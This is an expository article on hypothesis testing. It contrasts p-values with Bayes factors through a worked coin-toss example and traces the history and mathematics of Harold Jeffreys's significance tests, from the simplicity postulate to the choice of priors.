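# Bayes factors and p-values: Jeffreys's method of hypothesis testing and the dispute over its use

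## What do a p-value and a Bayes factor measure?

A hypothesis test uses data to judge a claim, such as that a drug has no effect or that a coin is fair. Most published tests produce a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as far out of line with the claim as the observed data if the claim is true. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and mathematician, built a system of tests on this ratio in the 1930s. Statisticians and philosophers still dispute whether the Bayes factor should replace the p-value or accompany it.

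A p-value and a Bayes factor can give quite different impressions of the same data. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, gets 61 heads, and wants to know whether the coin is fair.

### The null hypothesis and its p-value

No one can directly observe the coin's chance of landing heads. Statisticians call an unknown quantity like this a parameter, written here as θ. The null hypothesis, H0, is the claim being tested, which here is that the coin is fair (θ = 0.5). It is called a point null because it fixes the parameter at one exact value. That value usually stands for "no effect", but it need not. *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (Ting, 2026) gives the example of a drug trial in which the researchers care whether side effects stay within a tolerable limit. The alternative hypothesis, H1, is the claim that the tester compares with the null, such as "the coin is biased"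 or "the chance of heads is 0.6".

A test also needs a test statistic, a number computed from the data that grows as the data depart from the null. Here we can use the distance between the number of heads and 50. If the coin is fair, the number of heads varies between runs of 100 tosses, and the typical size of that variation, the standard error, is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 heads. The observed count is 11 heads above 50, so its distance in standard errors, written z, is 11/5 = 2.2. z depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the departure. The same 61 per cent of heads in 1,000 tosses would be about 7 standard errors from the null value.

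To get the p-value, start from the probability of exactly k heads in 100 tosses:

Pr(k heads | θ) = [100! / (k! (100 − k)!)] × θᵏ × (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

If θ is 0.5, the probabilities of 61, 62 and so on up to 100 heads add up to 0.0176. A two-sided test also counts equally large departures in the other direction. The probability of 39 or fewer heads is also 0.0176, so the p-value is 0.035.

The p-value means only that, if the coin is fair, about one run in 28 will be at least this lopsided. It is not the probability that the coin is fair, because the calculation assumes fairness. Nor is it the probability that chance alone produced the 61 heads. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, which the American Statistical Association approved in 2016, expressly rules out that reading. It adds that a small p-value may cast doubt on the assumptions behind the calculation instead of on the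 null. Here those assumptions include that the tosses are independent and that the experimenter would have reported the result whatever it was.

### Fisher's reading and Neyman and Pearson's

What should anyone do with a p-value of 0.035? The two classical answers differ, and textbooks often run them together.

Ronald Fisher, who made significance tests a standard tool of research, treated the p-value as a graded measure of conflict between the data and the null. Hubbard and Bayarri (2003), in *Confusion over Measures of Evidence (p's) versus Errors (α's)*, quote his account of what a small p-value implies: "Either an exceptionally rare chance has occurred or the theory is not true". Fisher called 5 per cent a usual and convenient level for ignoring weaker results but, as Ting recounts, he later denied that any scientist keeps one fixed level for all occasions. Some researchers who read p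 this way today convert it into "surprise", −log₂ p, measured in bits. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers, 2026) explains that five heads in a row from a fair coin carry 5 bits. The 61 heads carry 4.8 bits, so they conflict with the hypothesis of a fair coin about as much as five heads in a row would.

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson doubted that any test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence about a particular hypothesis. They argued, for example, that however improbable it is for a tight group of stars to form by chance, the improbability alone does not point to another cause. Coin tosses support their argument, since every particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, yet one such sequence must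 occur. Neyman and Pearson therefore looked for rules of behaviour which ensure that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong".

Such a rule can reject a true null or accept a false one. The tester caps the rate of the first error by choosing a significance level, alpha, before seeing the data. For 100 tosses and an alpha of 0.05, the rule is to reject fairness at 61 or more heads and at 39 or fewer. Adding 60 and 40 to the rejection region would raise the rate of false rejections to 5.7 per cent, above alpha. The observed count is just inside the region. If the chance of heads is really 0.6, the rule rejects fairness in about 46 per cent of runs and misses the bias in the rest. Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two errors to the investigator, and compared this choice with deciding how many judges' votes should convict a prisoner.

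On this second reading, the outcome is "reject" and the error rate is a property of the rule, so a tester who gets 75 heads reports the same alpha of 0.05 as one who gets 61. *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?* (Berger, 2003) compares the two readings for a test on ten normally distributed observations. When z rises from 2.3 to 2.9, Fisher's p-value falls from 0.021 to 0.0037, while the error rate Neyman reports stays at 0.05. A p-value is therefore not the error rate of the test that produced it. In the coin example the two are equal at 61 heads, both 3.5 per cent, because 61 is exactly on the edge of the rejection region. At 75 heads the p-value is below one in a million, but the rule's true rate of false rejections is still 3.5 per cent.

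*Divergence vs. Decision P-values* (2023) calls the two readings divergence p-values and decision p-values, and says they have not been distinguished because they are numerically equal in simple problems. It argues that the usual objections to p-values as evidence apply only to decision p-values. Many statisticians disagree. In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) call the disagreement over whether a p-value measures evidence at all "significant", and say that this is an understatement.

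### Likelihoods, priors and the Bayes factor

If we fix the data at 61 heads and let θ vary, the formula for k heads gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the parameter.

| Chance of heads, θ | Probability of exactly 61 heads |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0071 |
| 0.6 | 0.0799 |
| 0.61 | 0.0816 |
| 0.8 | 0.000006 |

Each of these is the probability of the data given one value of θ, not the probability of θ itself, so they need not add up to 1 across all values of θ.

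With the likelihood in hand, comparing the null with "θ = 0.6" takes one division. Both hypotheses fix the probability of every possible count; Neyman and Pearson called such hypotheses simple. The alternative "the coin is biased" is composite. It leaves θ open, and so gives 61 heads no definite probability at all. To get one, the tester has to state how much weight the hypothesis puts on each value of θ before anyone looks at the data. These weights are the prior distribution. Averaging the likelihood over them gives the marginal likelihood:

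Pr(data | H1) = ∫ Pr(data | θ) × prior(θ) dθ

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two hypotheses' marginal likelihoods. BF10 has the alternative in the numerator, so values above 1 favour the alternative. BF01 = 1/BF10 has the null in the numerator, and Jeffreys called it K. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, stress that the general definition averages the likelihood over the parameter's possible values. The older likelihood ratio tests use the best-fitting value instead. When both hypotheses are simple, there is no parameter to average over, and the Bayes factor reduces to a likelihood ratio.

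For the single alternative θ = 0.6, the number of possible orderings cancels and

BF10 = (0.6⁶¹ × 0.4³⁹) / 0.5¹⁰⁰ = 0.0799 / 0.0071 ≈ 11.2

The data are about 11 times as probable if the chance of heads is 0.6 as they are if the coin is fair.

Now let the alternative be "θ could be anything from 0 to 1", with equal weight everywhere, a uniform prior. The integral has a simple answer. Under a uniform prior all 101 possible counts, from 0 heads to 100, are equally probable, so the marginal likelihood of 61 heads is 1/101, or 0.0099. Then

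BF10 = 0.0099 / 0.0071 ≈ 1.4

With the same tosses and the same null, there is now almost no evidence against fairness. Only values of θ between 0.5 and about 0.71 make 61 heads more probable than a fair coin does, and they hold about a fifth of the uniform prior's weight. The rest of the weight is on values that make 61 heads less probable, and some of these, such as 0.2 or 0.9, make it nearly impossible. Including them lowers the average probability of 61 heads under the alternative. In general, a vague alternative spreads its probability over many results that did not occur. One of the main disputes over the method is how far a prior can move a Bayes factor and who should choose that prior.

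Kass and Raftery also describe the ratio as a measure of how well each hypothesis predicted the data. Each hypothesis gives a probability for every toss, based on the tosses before it. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, the probability of heads is always 1/2. Under the uniform prior, it starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one head, and in general is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). Multiplying the probabilities each hypothesis gave to the observed outcomes, then dividing one product by the other, gives 1.4 again. The uniform alternative predicts less well than the fair coin early on, when its probabilities vary widely, but makes up the difference later as they settle near 0.61.

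Neither Bayes factor shows that the coin is biased, or that its true chance of heads is 0.6. A chance of 0.61 fits the data slightly better, with a ratio of 11.5. No prior on θ can produce a larger BF10 from these data, because BF10 is an average of such ratios over the prior, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

### Two differences behind the dispute

A Bayes factor needs a specified alternative. The p-value of 0.035 was calculated from the null alone, so it stays the same whatever the alternative, but the Bayes factor was 11 for one alternative and 1.4 for another. Aust and colleagues make the same point with a run of five heads, for which the one-sided p-value is 0.031. The run is 32 times as probable with a two-headed coin as with fair tosses, but only about 1.2 times as probable if the person tossing gets heads about 51.5 per cent of the time. If the fifth toss were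 tails, the p-value would rise to 0.187, still a mild conflict with fairness, but the Bayes factor for fairness against the two-headed coin would be infinite, because that coin cannot land tails.

Defenders of the p-value can count its independence from an alternative hypothesis as a strength, because it lets a researcher check a model without having a better one. Listing every way a model might be wrong is often impossible. Hubbard and Bayarri ask whether the opposite of "normal with mean 0 and variance 1" would be a different mean, a different variance, or a non-normal distribution. Neyman, however, held that anyone who designs a satisfactory test without mentioning an alternative has one in mind unconsciously, and the choice of test statistic supports his view. If the 100 tosses had alternated strictly between heads and tails, the count of heads would be exactly 50 and its p-value 1, though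 nobody who saw the sequence would believe it came from independent tosses of a fair coin. A tester who counts heads has already chosen to look for a biased coin. To compute a Bayes factor, the tester must state that choice explicitly and in far more detail, by specifying the probability of every possible result under the alternative.

The other difference is that a Bayes factor can favour either hypothesis. A p-value can only count against the null. Fisher accepted this, and wrote in 1935, in a passage that Emory University's *Milk, Tea, and Statistics* reproduces, that an experiment may disprove the null hypothesis but never proves or establishes it. A large p-value can mean that the null is true, or merely that there were too few data to show it false. An evenly split coin makes the problem plain:

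| Result | Two-sided p-value | BF01 against the uniform alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 tosses | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 heads in 10 tosses | 1 | 2.7 |
| 50 heads in 100 tosses | 1 | 8.0 |

The p-value is the same in every row, while the Bayes factor in favour of fairness grows with the number of tosses.

Kass and Raftery describe molecular biologists whose theory of DNA repair implied the null hypothesis, that two proportions of mutant bacteria were equal. The observed proportions were nearly equal and a standard test did not reject equality, but the biologists knew that the test did not measure how much the data supported their theory. Kass had a similar problem with the shooting record of the basketball player Larry Bird, which looked consistent with a constant success rate over 44 games. The test could not show whether the rate was constant or 44 games were too few to reveal a change.

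Support for a null, however, depends on the alternative, just as support against it does. The 50 heads in 100 tosses favour fairness by 8 to 1 over a uniform spread of chances, but by only 1.02 to 1 over the single alternative θ = 0.51. 100 tosses are too few to distinguish a fair coin from one so slightly biased, even when the Bayes factor against a different alternative is 8.

### From a Bayes factor to a probability

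A BF10 of 11 invites the conclusion that the coin is 11 times as likely to be biased as fair. That conclusion needs one more number. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each hypothesis after the data:

Pr(H1 | data) = Pr(data | H1) × Pr(H1) / Pr(data)

Pr(H0 | data) = Pr(data | H0) × Pr(H0) / Pr(data)

Divide the first line by the second. The term Pr(data) cancels, which leaves

Pr(H1 | data) / Pr(H0 | data) = [Pr(data | H1) / Pr(data | H0)] × [Pr(H1) / Pr(H0)]

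or, in words, posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds. The prior odds are the relative probability of the two hypotheses before the data, and the posterior odds are their relative probability afterwards. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) accordingly defines the Bayes factor as the change that the data make in the odds. The prior odds are separate from the prior distribution. The distribution spreads weight over values of θ within one hypothesis, and goes into the Bayes factor. The odds weigh one whole hypothesis against the other, and stay outside it.

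When the alternative is θ = 0.6, BF10 is 11.2. If the coin comes from a drawer with equal numbers of fair and biased coins, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the posterior odds are 11.2 to 1, so the probability that the coin is biased is 11.2/12.2, or 92 per cent. If the drawer holds one biased coin for every 100 fair ones, the posterior odds are 0.112 to 1, and the probability of bias is about 10 per cent. The null is then still almost nine times as probable as the alternative, although the evidence is the same in both cases.

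| Alternative | BF10 | Probability of the alternative at prior odds of 1 to 1 | Probability of the alternative at prior odds of 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.6 | 11.2 | 92% | 10% |
| Uniform prior on θ | 1.4 | 58% | 1.4% |

Counting coins gives the same answer as the formula. Suppose we toss 10,000 fair coins and 100 coins with a 0.6 chance of heads 100 times each. About 71 of the fair coins and 8 of the biased ones will show exactly 61 heads, so a coin that shows 61 heads has about a 10 per cent chance of being biased. Neyman and Pearson's rule, applied to the whole collection, would reject the fairness of about 352 fair coins and 46 biased ones. Nearly nine in ten of the rejected coins would be fair, although the rule rejects only 3.5 per cent of the fair coins.

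## Why did Jeffreys reject tail probabilities and build a different test?

Jeffreys's work on significance tests grew out of an older problem of how a limited number of observations can make a general law probable. He wrote three papers on this problem with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch between 1919 and 1923, and later called that work the basis of everything he did on scientific inference.

### A general law under a uniform prior

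The philosopher C. D. Broad had posed the problem in 1918. Take a population of N members, an unknown number of them white. The standard treatment, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives every possible number of white members, from 0 to N, the same prior probability, 1/(N + 1). Now draw n members and find that all of them are white. If the whole population is white, this result is certain. Averaged over all the possible populations, its probability is 1/(n + 1). Bayes' theorem then gives

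Pr(all N are white | all n drawn are white) = [1/(N + 1)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(N + 1)

Suppose 1,000 members are drawn from a population of 1,000,000 and all are white. Under a uniform prior on the number of white members, the law "all are white" then has a probability of 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1 per cent. Raising that to 50 per cent would require inspecting half the population. Yet the same prior makes it 99.9 per cent probable that the next member drawn will be white. The law's probability is low because many other populations fit the draws almost as well and have the same prior weight. A population with a single non-white member, for example, yields 1,000 white draws with probability 0.999, and populations with two or three yield them almost as often.

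Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) report in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* that several mathematicians had found the formula before Broad, the earliest in 1799. They quote Jeffreys's later comment that, by this reasoning, we could never be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples, a result he called "preposterous".

Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed giving the law its own prior probability, which does not shrink as the population grows. Suppose "all are white" gets half the prior probability and the remaining compositions share the other half equally. The 1,000 white draws are certain under the law and have a probability of about 1/1,002 under the alternative. The Bayes factor for the law is therefore about 1,002, and the law's posterior probability is 99.9 per cent.

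Laplace's prior gives the same Bayes factor, 1,002. It differs only in the prior odds for the law, which it sets at 1 to 1,000,000, far too low for that factor to make the law probable.

| Prior probability of the law | Probability after 1,000 white draws |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,001 (Laplace) | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |

A single non-white draw reduces every figure in the right-hand column to zero.

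This argument starts from the premise that scientists are right to trust well-tested laws, and works back to a prior that lets them. Someone who thinks that no universal law deserves a high probability can keep Laplace's prior, which spreads probability evenly over the possible compositions of a population, and accept Broad's result. But nobody can consistently use that prior and also come to believe a law about an entire large population from a modest sample.

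### The simplicity postulate

Most laws of physics concern quantities, and here the rivals are even more numerous. In *Theory of Probability* (second edition, 1948) Jeffreys takes a falling body whose distance s below a fixed level at time t follows

s = a + ut + ½gt²

If observations at times t₁ to tₙ fit a law exactly, they also fit any law that adds the term f(t)(t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ), because that term is zero at each of those times. The function f can be almost anything, so infinitely many laws fit all the past observations but give different predictions for the next one. We cannot choose between them by deduction alone. Applied mathematicians choose the simplest, and Jeffreys denied that they do so merely for convenience. He pointed out that sailors trust the safety of their ships to planetary tables computed from the law of gravitation. If it is reasonable to rely on the simple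 law for predictions, he argued, it must have been more probable than the alternatives to begin with.

He called the resulting rule the simplicity postulate. His 1950 version applies when someone proposes adding an adjustable parameter to a law. It assigns half the prior probability to the old law, in which the parameter is zero, and half to the modified law, in which the parameter must be estimated from the data. The old law is then a point null hypothesis, and the modified law is a composite alternative.

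Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys’ Theory of Probability revisited*, complain that Jeffreys never makes clear what a "simplest law" is and offers little beyond common sense for preferring it. This is a fair criticism of his philosophy, but it matters less for his tests, which only compare a law with a parameter fixed at zero to the same law with the parameter free. The prior probability of one half is harder to defend, except as a convention for cases where nothing is known either way.

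### From the postulate to a test

Wrinch and Jeffreys published the odds form of Bayes' theorem in 1921, so they had the main pieces of a test more than ten years before Jeffreys built one. In the meantime, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a numerical example of the kind of prior such a test would need, in a paper he read in Cambridge in December 1931 and published in 1932.

The plant *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes, so Haldane reckoned that two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in 11 cases out of 12. If they do, half of the offspring should be "cross-overs", with new combinations of the parents' traits. If the genes share a chromosome, the cross-over rate may be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Haldane therefore put 11/12 of the prior on the single value 0.5 and spread the remaining 1/12 evenly below it. He then considered a family of 400 seedlings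 with 160 cross-overs. The probability of that count is about 0.000013 if the genes are on different chromosomes and 0.0050 if they share one, which gives a Bayes factor of about 386 in favour of a shared chromosome. Prior odds of 1 to 11 become posterior odds of 35 to 1, and the probability of different chromosomes falls from 92 per cent to 2.8 per cent.

Haldane also considered samples in which no member has some property. If k is the prior probability that the property never occurs, and the rest of the prior is uniform, the posterior probability that it never occurs is

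(n + 1)k / (nk + 1)

For k = ½ and n = 1,000 this is 0.999, the same as in the example of the white population, but here the population is unlimited in size. As n grows it approaches 1, however small k is. One of Haldane's examples of a well-supported law was that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. This law was contradicted within weeks of his lecture, when Harold Urey and colleagues announced the discovery of deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2.

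Etz and Wagenmakers argue that Haldane's paper probably spurred Jeffreys to turn his principle into a test. They have good evidence that Jeffreys knew the paper. He read a critical commentary on it in November 1932, and in 1936 he credited Haldane and himself with showing how sampling can establish general laws. In a footnote to *Theory of Probability* he wrote that Haldane's concentration of prior probability on one value "later became the basis of my significance tests".

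The evidence that the paper changed what Jeffreys did is weaker. He did not mention Haldane in the papers that introduced the tests, and Etz and Wagenmakers found no letters between the two men from those years, although Jeffreys recalled knowing him "very well". Haldane's purpose was also different. He wanted to estimate the cross-over rate in a way that allowed for both possibilities. He did not single out the ratio that Jeffreys made central, and he seems never to have used the method again. Etz and Wagenmakers still credit Wrinch and Jeffreys with the concept.

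Jeffreys needed a test for his work in seismology. He fitted polynomials to the times that earthquake waves take to travel various distances, and had to decide whether a curve needed its last term. He and Fisher had a controversy in 1933–4, which Aldrich (*The statistical education of Harold Jeffreys*, 2005) treats as a turning point, but they also exchanged letters. In a 1934 letter quoted by Wagenmakers and Ly (*History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, 2021), Jeffreys told Fisher that people usually kept such a term if it exceeded some arbitrary multiple of its standard error, whereas he wanted "a rule with some sort of argument behind it".

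He published his first such rules the next year, in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability* (1935). The first problem is to judge from samples of two populations whether the same proportion of each has some property. Jeffreys gives "no difference" a prior probability of one half and, if there is a difference, lets each proportion be anything from 0 to 1. He explains that the one half expresses only that we do not know whether this hypothesis is true, not how often such hypotheses are true. Where earlier knowledge makes a difference unlikely, he allows the investigator to demand stronger evidence for it.

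Jeffreys explained the reasoning in words in a 1936 paper. If there is no real difference, the observed difference should be about as large as its standard error. If an observed difference of that size came from a real difference, which might have been anywhere in a wide range, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the real difference to fall so close to zero. But if the observed difference is several standard errors, the hypothesis of no real difference would require the greater coincidence. The test measures how large a coincidence each hypothesis requires and favors the hypothesis that requires the smaller one.

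Alan Turing reached a related method during the Second World War, when he used likelihood ratios to identify letters in German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. He compared only simple hypotheses and called the ratio "the factor", which his statistical assistant I. J. Good later renamed the "Bayes factor". Turing may have known of Jeffreys's work in Cambridge, but Good believed Turing had probably found the method independently, because he thought Turing would have mentioned it if he had known.

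### The objections to tail areas

*Theory of Probability* (1939; third edition 1961) brought the tests together in one system. In the preface, Jeffreys says that he mostly agrees with what statisticians recommend in practice but disagrees with their theory. He argues that because they refuse to speak of the probability of a hypothesis, they cannot say what they mean when they decide between hypotheses. Many of his readers did not accept that starting point. Alexander Aitken, who refereed one of the papers on the tests for the Royal Society in 1937, rejected Jeffreys's conception of probability but recommended publication because anyone who disagreed would have to clarify his own opinions.

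The most quoted objection to p-values, which does not depend on that dispute, is that a p-value counts the whole tail of a distribution, not just the observed result. *On significance I* (2024) quotes a sentence from the 1939 edition saying that using p-values means a true hypothesis may be "rejected because it has not predicted observable results that have not occurred".

The example of 61 heads in 100 tosses illustrates his point. A fair coin gives exactly 61 heads with probability 0.0071, about a fifth of the p-value of 0.035. The rest of the p-value comes from counts that did not occur. A second hypothesis could rule out every count below 39 or above 61, give 39 and 61 the same probabilities as a fair coin does, and give each count in between at least the probability a fair coin gives it. Its p-value for 61 heads would be 0.014, so a tester with a significance level of 0.02 would reject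 it and keep the fair coin. The second hypothesis is rejected because it ruled out counts such as 65 and 70, which did not occur. The Bayes factor between the two hypotheses is exactly 1, because both give 61 heads the same probability.

A follower of Neyman and Pearson can answer that the tail is used to define an error rate. A tester who applies the 5 per cent rule to a fair coin will wrongly reject fairness whenever the count falls in the rejection region, so leaving out the counts that weren't observed would understate how often the rule errs. Fisher had given a similar reason for his own convention, that someone who follows up only deviations beyond two standard errors will follow a false lead about once in 22 trials.

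This answer works for the question of how often a procedure misleads its users. Jeffreys was asking how far one set of data supports one hypothesis, and an error rate settles that only with a further argument. Fisher was not well placed to supply that argument from Neyman's side, since Neyman (1956) reports that he disapproved "forcefully and vociferously" of the view of tests as "inductive behavior", meaning rules for how to act rather than what to believe. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who defends error rates, grants in *Neyman distinguishing tests of statistical hypotheses and tests of significance* (2015) that their role in inference needs an explicit philosophy. She holds that data support a claim when it has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. Jeffreys's objection also bears on stopping rules, because the results that might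 have occurred depend on when the experimenter planned to stop.

Jeffreys also complained that the usual method takes no account of how probable the data are under the alternative. Data that are improbable under the null can be even more improbable under the alternative. If the only alternative to a fair coin is one with a 0.8 chance of heads, 61 heads in 100 tosses is about 1,170 times as probable with the fair coin, yet the p-value is still 0.035.

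This criticism needs qualifying when applied to Neyman and Pearson, because their tests do use alternatives. For two simple hypotheses, their best test at a given alpha rejects the null for the results with the highest likelihood ratios in favour of the alternative. But the alternative only helps to choose the rule, and applying the rule can still lead to a strange conclusion. Suppose we test a fair coin against one with a 0.8 chance of heads, using 100 tosses and an alpha of 0.02. The best test rejects fairness at 61 heads or more, even though exactly 61 heads is 1,170 times less probable under the alternative than under the null.

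Neyman and Pearson would reply that 0.02 is a bad choice here. Moving the cutoff to 66 heads makes each kind of error rarer than 1 in 1,000, and the tester would then accept that the coin is fair after seeing 61 heads. The theory therefore has a remedy, but it doesn't help investigators who use 0.05 out of habit instead of weighing both errors each time.

Jeffreys also objected to the habit of using a fixed threshold. Fisher set his at about two standard errors because it was convenient. One false lead in 22 trials is a consequence of that choice, not a reason to prefer 22 to 15 or 50. Jeffreys instead derived the threshold as the point where the data favour neither hypothesis, and found that it rises with the number of observations. When he compared two proportions, it was about 1.9 standard errors with 100 observations in each sample and about 3.2 with 100,000, so no constant multiple can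 be right for both. He argued in 1937 that keeping a constant multiple would amount to either making the prior probability of the null hypothesis depend on the number of observations or assuming that real differences shrink as measurement improves.

Egon Pearson answered in 1953, in a discussion of work by Dennis Lindley that had led to a similar threshold that changed with sample size. Pearson said that anyone who wants this behaviour can legitimately lower alpha as the sample grows. A large sample detects real effects so reliably that the tester can give up some of that ability to get fewer false rejections. He did not claim that his own school had always known this, and said that if it had not, that only showed the value of looking at a problem from several points of view.

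Jeffreys's threshold also rests on assumptions, but unlike the unexplained multiple it replaced, it is derived from premises that a critic can inspect and dispute. When he compared two sets of measurements in 1935, his result depended on the range within which a real difference might lie, and he conceded that the investigator must know something about that range beforehand. If the range had no limit, no number of observations could establish a difference.

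### The letters of 1937

Jeffreys still expected little disagreement over actual data. In 1937 he wrote to Fisher about an anomaly in the motion of Venus. It was 3.5 standard errors from its predicted value, but Jeffreys attributed it to chance on the basis of his own test. It was one of 15 such quantities, and the probability that at least one would deviate that far was 0.006. Fisher was inclined to trust the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who also thought it accidental, but added that 0.006 was "amply small enough to claim significance" if anyone had a theory that required such a deviation.

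Jeffreys replied that he and Fisher would disagree about an inference only "once in a blue moon", and that in those cases both of them would be a bit doubtful. He thought people had an exaggerated idea of their quarrel, and that the two of them might be partly to blame. In 1983 he said that after this exchange he and Fisher "were great friends".

Jeffreys and Fisher agreed less than the tone of the letters suggests. They agreed only for ordinary sample sizes, and more about where to set the threshold for significance than about how strong the evidence is at that threshold. In 1938 Jeffreys calculated that, with 5 to 30 observations, a result exactly at Fisher's 5 per cent point never favours a new parameter by more than about 2 to 1. Jeffreys also kept up the argument over foundations. He wrote in 1937 that Fisher's practice did not follow from Fisher's postulates, but "something very like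 it, follows from mine".

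## How does Jeffreys's test work, and how did he choose its priors?

Jeffreys based nearly all of his tests on the simplicity postulate, assigning half of the prior probability to the null value of a new parameter, usually zero, and spreading the other half over the values the parameter might have if the null is false. Because the halves are equal, the posterior odds equal K, the Bayes factor in favour of the null.

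### The basic formula

Suppose that the data give an estimate a of the new parameter α, with standard error s. In samples of reasonable size, the estimate roughly follows a normal distribution around the true value. A continuous estimate has no chance of hitting any exact number, so the calculation uses probability density, which is probability per unit of length:

p(a | α) = [1 / (s√(2π))] × exp(−(a − α)² / 2s²)

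Under the null hypothesis α is zero, which gives

p(a | H0) = [1 / (s√(2π))] × exp(−a² / 2s²)

Under the alternative, let α lie anywhere in a range of length m, with no value more probable than another. The prior density is then 1/m across the range, and the marginal likelihood is

p(a | H1) = ∫ (1/m) × p(a | α) dα ≈ 1/m

The integral comes to about 1/m because the area under a normal curve is 1, and nearly all of it lies within three standard errors of a. The approximation therefore needs a range much longer than s, with a well inside it. Dividing the null's marginal likelihood by the alternative's gives

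K = [m / (s√(2π))] × exp(−a² / 2s²)

For the coin that landed heads 61 times in 100, the chance of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, so m is 1. The standard error is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.11 above the null value, or 2.2 standard errors. The formula gives 7.98 × 0.089 = 0.71, and the exact calculation gives 0.72.

The exponential factor measures how well the null fits. It is 1 when the estimate equals the null value, 0.14 at two standard errors and 0.011 at three. The other factor, m/(s√(2π)), is the number of standard errors that fit into the range, divided by about 2.5. It favours the null, as a correction for choosing the best-fitting value after seeing the data. Jeffreys wrote that if we pick this value, "we must allow for the fact that it is a selected value". For example, a chance of heads of 0.61 makes the data about 11 times as probable as a fair coin does, but 0.61 was only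 one value in the range the alternative allowed. That range was 20 standard errors long, so the correction is 8, and 11/8 gives the BF10 of 1.4 found earlier.

The correction grows with the amount of data. The standard error of a mean is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single observation and n the number of observations. Putting this into the formula, and writing z for a/s, gives

K = A√n × exp(−z²/2), with A = m / (σ√(2π))

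Quadrupling the number of observations halves the standard error. The null's predictions then cluster twice as tightly around zero, which doubles their density there. The alternative's density stays at 1/m, because its predictions depend much more on where α might be than on measurement error. So 50 heads in 100 tosses give a K of 8, and 200 heads in 400 tosses give 16. Wagenmakers and Ly point out that Jeffreys presented almost every Bayes factor he proposed in this form, with a factor of √n. In very large samples, that factor can make K favor the null even when z is large enough for any significance test to reject it.

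If the standard error is larger than the whole range, the approximation fails and K stays close to 1, because the measurements are too crude to add anything to what the tester already knew about α.

The prior need not be flat. If its density at α is f(α), and f changes little over a few standard errors, the same steps give

K = exp(−a² / 2s²) / [s√(2π) × f(a)]

Only the prior's height near the estimate affects K. *Bayes Factors for Research Workers* (Ly, 2017) describes an equivalent calculation, the Savage–Dickey ratio. This is the height of α's posterior distribution at the null value divided by the height of its prior there, assuming that the alternative is true. With a flat prior, the posterior is a normal curve centred on a. Its height at zero is exp(−a²/2s²)/(s√(2π)) and the prior's height is 1/m, so the ratio is again K. The data favour the null if the posterior is higher than the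 prior at zero.

Jeffreys's 1935 paper illustrates the choice of m with an earthquake wave that two instruments record at slightly different times. The investigator can use the theory of the instruments to estimate roughly how large a systematic delay could be. Jeffreys added that m need not be accurate, because it enters only through its logarithm. That is true of the threshold at which K equals 1, which is 2.0 standard errors when the range is 20 standard errors long and 3.0 when the range is ten times longer. But K itself is proportional to m, so anyone who reports K as a measure of evidence will get a value ten times larger if the range is ten times longer.

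In one of his own applications, Jeffreys tested whether objects that Sigmund Freud had classed as male or female symbols tend to have names of the matching grammatical gender. In Latin, leaving out neuters, 27 of 44 names for male symbols were masculine, compared with 10 of 47 for female ones. K was 1/296 for Latin and 1/30 for German, which favoured an association, but 3.7 for Welsh, which favoured no association. Jeffreys did not conclude that Welsh lacks the association. Welsh has made the old neuter nouns masculine, and names of female symbols had been neuter more often than names of male ones, so he argued that this change partly cancelled the original pattern.

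Robert and colleagues compared Jeffreys's approximate K for such two-by-two tables with simulated values. Jeffreys's figures always erred towards the null, sometimes by enough to reverse the conclusion. An error in that direction cannot explain the Latin and German results, but it may have inflated the Welsh one.

### Parameters that both hypotheses share

Most tests involve unknown quantities besides the one under test. A test of whether the mean μ of some measurements is zero, for example, also involves their standard deviation σ, which is unknown whether or not the mean is zero. Jeffreys called σ an old parameter and μ a new one; statisticians now call σ a nuisance parameter.

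Jeffreys used a prior density proportional to 1/σ for σ, which gives the interval from 1 to 2 the same weight as the interval from 2 to 4. The total weight is infinite, so no constant can scale it to 1, and statisticians call such a prior improper. Its scale is therefore arbitrary, but replacing 1/σ with c/σ, for any positive c, multiplies both marginal likelihoods by c and leaves their ratio unchanged.

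The shape of this prior also matters little. Jeffreys showed that in large samples each marginal likelihood contains the prior density of the old parameter at its estimated value. If the old and new parameters are orthogonal, meaning roughly that an error in estimating one does not shift the estimate of the other, the estimate is nearly the same under both hypotheses, so the density cancels. If they are not orthogonal, the two densities still nearly cancel when the prior is vague, so only detailed earlier knowledge of the old parameter can change K much.

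None of this applies to the parameter under test, which appears only in the alternative. A uniform prior over the whole number line would need a density of zero everywhere to integrate to 1, and Jeffreys concluded that K would always be infinite. Robert and colleagues point out that K is instead undefined under an improper prior, because the density can be multiplied by any positive constant c, which divides K by c.

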